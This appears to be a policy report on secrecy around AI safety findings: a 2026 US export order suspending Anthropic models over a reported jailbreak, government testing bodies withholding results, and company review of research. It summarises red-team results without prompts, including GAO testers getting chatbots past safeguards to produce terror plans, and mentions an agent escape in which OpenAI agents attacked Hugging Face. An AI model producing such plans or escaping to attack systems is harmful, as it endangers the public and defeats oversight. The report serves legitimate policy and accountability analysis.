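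Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that no review by other departments was necessary. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The available evidence suggests the bypass was narrow, but the government hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders can't compare the two.

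### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The rule lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, without first issuing a public regulation. Officials have often used such letters to control sales of chip equipment to China.

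Applying an export control to everyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful resident was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

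Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. The government could reply that users can train a copy from enough answers, which is called distillation, but the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

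A different theory, which the June letter did not use, would matter more to researchers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from an AI model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. A researcher could then need a licence to send a transcript containing such an answer to a colleague abroad. Once she had lawfully published the transcript, the exemption for published information should apply.

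Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already written to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the required public-notice process, whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

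### How the government reversed the order

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. A second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners the same day. TechCentral quotes Sam Altman's objection: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

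The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, and continued to coordinate with the government on giving others access. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

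Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give it reports on misuse before publishing them. This resembles the 1981 cryptography arrangement, except that the government had just shut down the company's product. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

The order did not forbid Amazon's researchers or anyone else to publish the bypass, but it indirectly affected research because nobody outside Anthropic could test the suspended models. The order may also discourage reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already suspect that fear of lawsuits leads some companies to ignore reports of jailbreaks, and they cite a warning from legal scholars that written records of a risk can help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that expects a report to lead to a ban on its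 product has another reason to avoid creating a record.

Much of this secrecy was unnecessary. The government could have published the letter, named the type of capability that worried it, and explained what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted without revealing Amazon's prompts.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds current and former officials and government contractors, although it can also apply to people who pass on secrets received from them. The Patents Act 1977 allows secrecy directions much like the American ones. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can use export orders to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information only if the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be.

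In the European Union, member states are responsible for their own national security, so secrecy law is national. The EU's dual-use regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The exemption for basic research is narrower than the American one for "fundamental" research, because it excludes work aimed mainly at a specific practical goal. A test of whether a model helps people attack networks might not qualify. In 2013, a Dutch court ruled that Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to send his H5N1 paper abroad for publication, though an appeal court later annulled the ruling.

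China restricts private finders more directly. Its 2021 rules on flaws in network products require vendors to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and may not disclose an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. If it does, a researcher in China could report it to the model's foreign developer but not to an overseas coordinator such as CERT/CC. China's state-secrets law also covers scientific and technological secrets.

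### Proposals to classify AI research

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI. Certain agencies would be able to classify some types of research, even when private groups do it, and authors who published it would face penalties like those for releasing other classified information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting research that advances dangerous AI capabilities and suggests that countries could start by limiting its publication and funding.

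Both proposals are mainly about research that makes AI more powerful. They could still affect safety findings, because a better elicitation method may also show people how to get more capability out of a model.

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order told three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process also sets the threshold at which the government's voluntary testing framework, which was still confidential in September, applies to a model. This makes the government's own tests secret, but it doesn't classify an independent researcher's results.

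The best argument for broader classification is that voluntary restraint fails if one group refuses to cooperate, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A law could bind every laboratory, and criminal penalties would deter people who would otherwise ignore a committee's advice. If a method would remain dangerous for decades, restricting it by law could be worth a substantial loss of openness.

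The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, however. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* notes that scientists had discovered much of the physics behind the atomic bomb openly, and that building the weapon required enormous infrastructure. Secrecy and the scarcity of uranium and factories therefore both limited the weapon's spread. A jailbreak may need only an account and a few lines of text, so secrecy would be nearly the only barrier, and it would fail whenever someone rediscovered the method.

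Classification would also make errors harder to correct. Foreign developers whose systems have the same flaw might never receive a warning, and critics without clearances couldn't check an alarming result. Officials could also hide their own mistakes. The law bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but the ban is hard to enforce when outsiders can't see what officials classified.

If Congress creates such a power, the power should cover only specified methods and artefacts and leave researchers free to publish that a hazard exists and how large it is. Each restriction should expire unless an independent court renews it. Researchers would also need permission to warn every affected developer, including those abroad.

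## Government evaluators that keep their findings back

A government can decline to publish the results of its own tests of AI models without needing a secrecy law. The main American testing centre has published nothing since officials told it to stop in June 2026. Its British counterpart has been more open but also withholds a good deal.

### Who gets the results

A state testing body can do several things with a result, and it often combines them.

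| What the testing body does | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tells only the developer | The developer can repair the model before attackers learn of the flaw | Customers, and other developers whose models have the same flaw |
| Briefs other agencies | Agencies can protect their own systems, or use the flaw for spying | The developer, if nobody tells it, and everyone who relies on its model |
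| Publishes everything | Researchers can check the tests and defenders can act | Users of a model that nobody has repaired, and the testers, who can't reuse their questions |
| Publishes a summary | Customers and legislators learn how serious the problem is | Researchers who want to replicate the test |
| Publishes nothing | Officials avoid criticism, and attackers get no hints | Anyone outside government who has to decide whether to trust the model |

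In ordinary coordinated disclosure, an evaluator tells the developer first and publishes a summary later. This suits most findings, but a state body may have trouble following it because the officials who control its budget can have their own reasons for wanting a result withheld.

### How the American centre stopped publishing

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

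The centre could publish the work because it was unclassified. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Businesses could use these figures to choose a model, and attackers could learn little from them because the jailbreak was already well known. The American government could also publish them easily because they embarrassed a Chinese company.

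The centre's position weakened in the spring of 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Officials share those assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention CAISI, although officials have to consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST. It also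 bars officials from using the section on model testing to require a licence for releasing a model.

The following week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some sources described a struggle over who should evaluate models, so concern about hazardous findings may have been only part of the reason.

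The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified process and the voluntary framework for testing models. If the halt was only meant to last until then, the centre should have resumed publishing in August, but it still had not done so in November.

### The request for the framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Policymakers and others expected to see it because Trump's order had classified only the measuring process, not the framework. But the official said the White House would not share documents with everyone merely because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

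Unnamed sources soon described parts of the framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports them as saying that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, that it excludes models with downloadable weights, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If they are right, a company could read the framework and still not know whether its next model was covered.

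On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of government power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), it wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal basis for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearing house for software flaws that the White House launched in July. Protect Democracy stressed that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

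The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by the little-known site Bot Mutiny, is the fullest public account of the refusal and summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

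| Records | Pages | Government's grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government lists as the record on legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

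The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the government's use of it is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official who made the remark may have been imprecise. It may also be that only some passages are classified, but then the government would normally have to release the rest, and it claimed that it could not separate out anything releasable. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

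The earliest message about trusted partners in the list of withheld records dates from 25 June, so officials were choosing who got early access more than a month before they finished the framework for those decisions.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

By early November, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had no permanent leader. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. According to the story, the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer gives a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much, but on either figure the American centre would be poorly equipped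 to test models from several companies.

The story's most worrying and least certain claim comes from two former officials, who said anonymously that an office of the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people thought closer ties might bring the centre more money and attention. Critics feared that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced a finding that officials changed, but outsiders would have no way to notice a change because the reports are unpublished.

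### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has never published everything. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game its tests, and would publish a selection of results without proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. The results it released that May identified five models only by colour. Readers learned that safeguards were generally weak, but customers couldn't tell which results applied to the model they used.

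AISI's findings have since also appeared in developers' own reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have passed its findings to the companies privately, so their absence from the reports is weak evidence about the quality of its work. AISI's case does show that a state tester can help a company fix a model and still get some public credit. However, the company writes the report and can choose the mildest accurate description of a flaw.

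In September, Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that AISI has typically tested models before release, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions. A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies". AISI might still get the models after the American review, but all three were already on sale, so its findings would come too late to affect the launch.

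AISI's access was reportedly at risk because Washington wanted to go first. That reason would apply equally to an institute that published nothing, so publishing doesn't appear to have been the cause. No reports suggest that developers pushed for CAISI's silence either. OpenAI argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities the same week Trump signed the executive order. Sam Altman, whose company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for American review, said in September that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important, according to CBS News.

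Still, both institutes test unreleased models only because companies agree to it, and an institute that expects to lose access may soften a report before anyone complains. METR has admitted that needing good relations with AI companies influenced how it handled their redactions. Outsiders would see no sign that a state institute under the same pressure had ever suffered for publishing. A law requiring developers to provide access would remove most of that pressure.

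### The case for keeping results secret

A published test can help attackers as well as the public. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model to pass a test they had seen. These are good reasons to withhold the test tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but much weaker reasons to withhold a seven-page description of how companies submit a model.

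Publishing the list of trusted partners is harder to justify, because it would reveal to thieves which organisations hold powerful unreleased models, and some of those organisations are probably easier to break into than OpenAI. But the government could publish the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them. An excluded hospital group could then see whether it was eligible to apply.

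A related argument is that harmless details become dangerous when someone combines them. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office recently took its public reports offline, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is plausible for new reports, but removing old ones achieves little, since any competent adversary will have kept copies. The law requires the office to post its annual reports. It had already lost about 74% of its staff, and critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight.

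Secrecy can also have intelligence value. A columnist at Semafor argues that early access is really meant to give the US government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and that any government would want to keep these private. This is a convincing explanation of official behaviour. It also means that the NSA, which would benefit from an unrepaired flaw, helps decide what others learn about the model. In the Fable 5 case there was probably little to protect, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same thing. When a flaw does have intelligence value, someone outside the NSA should decide whether to warn the people it exposes.

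Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. They are more likely to give testers customer lists, internal results and unreleased models if they trust that competitors won't see them. The government's letter in the Protect Democracy case makes this argument about the partner lists, which the government derived from companies' confidential customer lists. But companies cooperated with the British institute even though some of its findings became public, and CAISI had testing agreements with leading developers while it was still publishing. Candour therefore seems to depend on protecting particular facts, which an evaluator can do without hiding its conclusions.

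### What secrecy has cost

Nobody outside government can check a secret evaluation for mistakes. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June order took them offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on them. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Publishing the results would have helped critics of the order if CAISI found the danger was modest, or helped the government defend itself if CAISI found something serious.

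Secrecy also makes political pressure harder to resist. The rapid dismissal of a director and the reported instruction to stop publishing would concern staff at any testing body. If an official asks for a different result, an evaluator that works in secret has no published finding to point to and has to persuade the official in private.

The people with the least information may face the most risk. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that allies, researchers and companies outside the process have to guess how it works. Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of escape that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI and the outside investigators published long accounts of that attack within about six weeks. Those accounts had serious gaps, but the public learned more from them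 about the accident than it has from the government about its routine testing.

Five Democratic senators warned in a letter of 3 August that customers may turn to Chinese models if an unexplained government process can suddenly cut off American ones. The warning is speculative, and the senators cited no customer who had switched, but it gives even officials who care mainly about competition with China a reason to publish the rules.

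### Ways to publish part of the results

The senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The same format would suit an evaluation. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into one type of industrial control system. The public part could give the model's name, the general type of attack, the success rate, a comparison with older models and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The annex would hold the test tasks, the transcripts and the names of the affected products. Unless the public part is written first, officials will tend to move inconvenient findings into the annex.

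Briefing legislators in private is easier to arrange, and it lets elected critics question officials about the details. It worked poorly here because it depended on the administration's willingness to answer. The senators wanted a reply within 30 days. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing for information. A legislator who does get a classified briefing can't repeat it to the hospital or water company that needs a warning.

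Delayed release works best for findings that are no longer dangerous once the problem is fixed. A testing body could publish a summary 90 days after telling the developer, or when the model goes on sale if that is later. The testing body should set this deadline before the test, so that nobody can extend it because the result is awkward.

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, once each. Two tests concerned a bombing and two an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four chatbots resisted at some point, but the testers got around the safeguards and obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. Outside experts judged that the plans would work. GAO published these conclusions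 in a November 2026 report but withheld the prompts, the instructions and which model had produced which plan.

Readers lost little when GAO withheld the models' names, because one test per model is far too few for a ranking. The larger limitation is that GAO didn't compare the models with an ordinary search engine, which it could have done without making the report more dangerous. Without that comparison, a workable plan doesn't establish uplift. GAO's tests did show that a public body can warn people about products already on sale without asking the developers for access.

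GAO could also audit the government's own testing. Hickok notes that the June order gives GAO no role, but it ran its chatbot tests because one senator, Maggie Hassan, asked it to. If it received another request, auditors with security clearances could compare a sample of CAISSI's unpublished reports with what officials told developers, legislators and the public. They could then publish how many serious flaws the centre had found, how many the developers had fixed, and whether anyone outside the centre had changed its conclusions.

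## Testing a review process for consistency, openness and commercial bias

Auditors with access to an organisation's unpublished findings would still need a way to judge whether it had withheld the right ones. A company can sincerely believe that a finding is dangerous and also be glad that customers won't read it. Because motives are hard to prove, auditors will usually learn more by testing the company's decisions for consistency, openness and independence.

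### What an assessor should ask for

A consistent process treats similar findings alike, regardless of which company they embarrass. To test this, the assessor needs a list of every finding that reached review, with its hazard, the company it reflected badly on, the time the review took and the changes reviewers requested. She can then compare similar findings. If a company published a jailbreak of a rival's model after 90 days but has kept a similar jailbreak of its own model secret for a year, it should explain why. A company should also explain why its reporting channel is secretive for biological jailbreaks but open for cyber jailbreaks, although hazard may justify part of that difference. The assessor can also send the same summary to two groups of reviewers, with the company's own name in one version and a competitor's in the other.

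Reviewers will sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, so it helps to measure how often they do. Navaie applied his rules for scoring research to eight alignment papers and reports a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scoring a finished paper is probably easier than deciding whether to publish a hazardous finding, but a review committee could report kappa for a sample of its own cases.

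An open process lets outsiders see that reviewers withheld something, why, and until when. Redaction statements and public logs of restrictions can show this without revealing the finding, as long as they are complete. The assessor can check the log's completeness by choosing 20 withheld findings from the company's internal records and looking for each one in the log. She should also ask former employees about findings they remember, in case the internal records have gaps too. A company is entitled to keep an invention from its competitors for a while, but not to call that a safety measure, so the log should distinguish findings withheld because they are hazardous from those withheld because of trade secrets, legal risk or reputation.

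A review process is independent if someone with no stake in the company's sales or reputation can overrule its decisions. The assessor needs to know who appoints, pays and can dismiss that person, how often that person has overruled management, and what happened afterwards. If management has won all of its last 50 disputes, the right of appeal probably has little effect. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies that could hear serious or unresolved concerns from embedded evaluators. They would send particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's oversight body failed to act. An oversight body tied to the company may still care about the company's reputation, so an outside arbitrator would pass this test more easily.

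### Allegations against Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-documented dispute is from 2020, when Google introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including face analysis, the oil industry, China and biases in Google's own services. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) carries the original Reuters story by Dave and Dastin. Some of its claims are based on documents and others on what people told the reporters.

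| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing some topics | Internal webpages |
| Google wanted the review partly to protect its reputation | An internal webpage that mentions "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues" |
| A senior manager told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" | Internal correspondence that someone read to Reuters |
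| The same paper lost its concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation | A draft that Reuters compared with the published version |
| Reviewers had another paper soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate | One unnamed source |
| Authors of a third paper removed a discussion of copyright and European privacy law after review | One unnamed person |
| Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm | The opinion of four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell |

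The paper whose concerns were cut was about recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. The published version said that these systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The manager had also told the authors not to hide from the real challenges, so the message was not an order to suppress the problem. Still, the final wording nearly reversed the draft's. The paper whose legal discussion was cut had found that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text, as Nasr and colleagues later showed with ChatGPT. Google let the authors publish that finding.

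Google declined to comment. Its website said its scientists had "substantial" freedom. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said that month that the company was working to improve its paper reviews. He was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean said her paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

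Dean also said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters found at least three requests to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light. Those three requests may be a small share of the total or only the ones that reached journalists.

The 2025 allegations against Google DeepMind rest mostly on interviews. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

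The most serious claim is in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, where researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back the OpenAI work is hard to explain if DeepMind simply wanted to make Google look better than its rivals. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI, or may have been following coordinated disclosure.

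DeepMind's reply favours the latter explanation. The company says it follows responsible disclosure and gives others time to fix flaws, according to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us that summarises the Financial Times story. An assessor could check this by asking when DeepMind told OpenAI about each flaw, when OpenAI fixed it, and whether the paper then appeared. Two studies of OpenAI's models that DeepMind researchers published in 2023 and 2024 would make good comparisons. The reply does not explain a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive research, since no one has to fix anything during those months.

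Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observes that AI companies more broadly now keep research private that they might once have shared. Secrecy can also harm the company that practises it. Researchers at Zeki, which studies the movement of AI staff, told Fortune that the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind did lose more staff at about the same time, but competitors were also recruiting heavily, so the rules may have had little to do with it.

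At OpenAI, the dispute was about economics. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays an account from WIRED's sources that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes WIRED's summary, in which four people close to the situation claimed that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded its work in this area.

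The farewell message is good evidence of what Cunningham believed, but not good evidence that a manager blocked a particular paper. OpenAI could answer the charge by listing the economic studies it started and what happened to each. It could hardly cite hazard as a reason for secrecy, because a forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Before the dispute, in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and reassigned that team's economic researchers, according to Fortune (2024).

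In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that the non-disclosure agreements in closed bug bounties for jailbreaks do more to protect companies' reputations than to protect the public. They quote OpenAI's terms, which cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". That wording is broader than the hazard requires, but we can't tell from it why OpenAI chose it, and lawyers often draft agreements broadly out of habit. Anthropic has written that researchers might sell jailbreaks on a black market if they had no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. This is a good reason to run a bounty, but it doesn't justify making its secrecy permanent.

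Moving a team within a company can matter even if nobody blocks a paper. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google was moving 90 people who assess AI's risks and social effects out of DeepMind. They tested for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, among other things, and some feared the move would damage their work. Working outside the laboratory that builds the models could make the assessors more independent, but only if they kept their access to those models.

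### The charge that companies exaggerate danger

AI companies are also accused of the opposite, overstating danger for commercial gain. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, and fear of misuse can justify keeping models closed so that customers have to pay for access. Some researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity in this way with GPT-2. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that he was perplexed by how little attention the industry's warnings about misaligned AI received. He noted that some people considered the warnings "galaxy brained marketing".

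A true warning can also be good advertising, so the fact that a company benefited from one is weak evidence of commercial bias. An assessor should first check whether the company compared the model's capabilities with what people could already do. Anthropic published such a comparison after the government suspended Fable 5. A cautious company would also make that comparison when it announces a dangerous capability, even though the result might make its new model look ordinary.

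The sales a company gives up are a more ambiguous sign of its motives. Withholding a model from everyone loses sales, but offering it only to selected partners may lose very few and can make the model more desirable. Checking whether the restriction fits the claimed danger is more informative. If a company withholds a paper because the method could help attackers, it should still be able to publish the success rate. If it withholds the only test on which a competitor's model did better, preventing attacks probably wasn't its main reason.

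A company that sincerely claims a model is dangerous should let an outside evaluator check the claim, accept the same rules for its own models that it recommends for open ones, and correct the claim if it turns out to be too strong. OpenAI's record on GPT-2 is mixed by these standards. It offered little evidence when it first announced the danger, but it later published measurements and released the full model.

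Other people can also exaggerate a company's claim when they repeat it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited software flaws at costs "as low as under $50 per run". Anthropic itself explained that the $50 run was one of a thousand. An assessor should therefore read the original claim before accusing the company of hype.

### How selective release misleads readers

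Suppose a company's researchers finish 80 studies of its models, 40 favourable to the company and 40 unfavourable. Reviewers clear 95% of the favourable studies and 70% of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 38 favourable studies and 28 unfavourable ones, so the favourable share appears to be 58% (38 out of 66) when it is really 50%. This can happen even if every published study is accurate and the company truthfully says that it publishes most of its unfavourable studies.

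The gap between 95% and 70% looks like bias, but reviewers with no bias at all could produce it. Unfavourable safety studies are more likely to describe a working attack, which reviewers have good reason to withhold. Suppose this is true of half the unfavourable studies:

| Type of study | Submitted | Cleared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, low hazard | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Unfavourable, low hazard | 20 | 19 | 95% |
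| Unfavourable, high hazard | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The totals are the same as before, although reviewers treated all the low-hazard studies alike. The assessor therefore has to compare studies of similar hazard. Somebody other than the company's reviewers should rate the hazard, because a biased reviewer can label an embarrassing study dangerous.

Readers get the wrong impression whether or not the reviewers are biased. The company can correct it by publishing the results of the 11 high-hazard studies with the methods redacted. Readers would then see 38 favourable studies and 39 unfavourable ones.

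Delay can have a similar effect even if every study is eventually published. Suppose the company finishes its 80 studies at an even pace over a year, publishes the favourable ones immediately and holds each unfavourable one for six months. At the end of the year, readers have seen 40 favourable studies and 20 unfavourable ones, so the favourable share appears to be 67%. If the company continued at the same pace, the share would still appear to be 57% after two years. For a fast-moving product, the unfavourable studies may also come out after customers have chosen a model or legislators have voted.

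Changes of tone are harder to count. If reviewers clear a paper but persuade its authors to replace concerns with promises, a log would list it as published in full. To detect the change, an assessor needs to compare the drafts with the published version, as Reuters did with the recommender-system paper.

### Why withheld work is hard to measure, and how registration helps

Outsiders see the 66 published studies and don't know that there were 80. Former employees may know about some of the other 14, but they tend to know their own projects best, and those who speak to journalists may have had unusually bad experiences, because satisfied employees have less reason to come forward. Even perfect records of submitted papers would omit studies that researchers never started because they expected trouble. Google's rule that researchers consult other departments before pursuing some topics could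 have discouraged some studies this way.

Small samples also make bias harder to detect. With 40 studies of each type, the 25-point gap in clearance rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 41 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten of each, the interval would include zero. A company that reviews a few hazardous findings a year could be badly biased for several years before it had enough cases to show the bias statistically, so assessors should also read individual cases.

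Registering studies in advance solves part of the problem. Before they knew the results, researchers would give an outside registry their question, method, planned analysis and a date for reporting what they found. If a company registered 80 studies and published 66, of which 38 were favourable, readers would know that 14 were missing and could ask about each of them. They could also work out that the favourable share of all 80 was between 47.5% (if all 14 were unfavourable) and 65% (if all 14 were favourable).

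Navaie preregistered the plan for his larger study of alignment papers, so readers can see how far his ten-paper pilot falls short of that plan and will notice if the full study never appears. He has also promised to record any departures from the plan.

A hazardous study may need a sealed registration, because its title could reveal what the researchers were looking for. The registry could publish only the date and a broad category, such as "cyber capability test", and keep the rest sealed until the company publishes or an auditor asks for it. The company should still have to report when the study ended and whether it withheld the result.

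Registration has gaps. Nobody can register an accidental discovery in advance, such as the request that made ChatGPT repeat its training data, so staff should enter such findings in an internal log on the day they make them. A company could also run an unregistered trial first, then register only the studies whose results it expected to like. An auditor could look for this by comparing the registry with records of each team's computing time.

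### What the 2026 AI Safety Index can add

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most convenient comparison of AI companies. Its summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Five companies answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes.

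Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Not every expert graded every category, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each category and then averaged the category scores. The maximum score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ |
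| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
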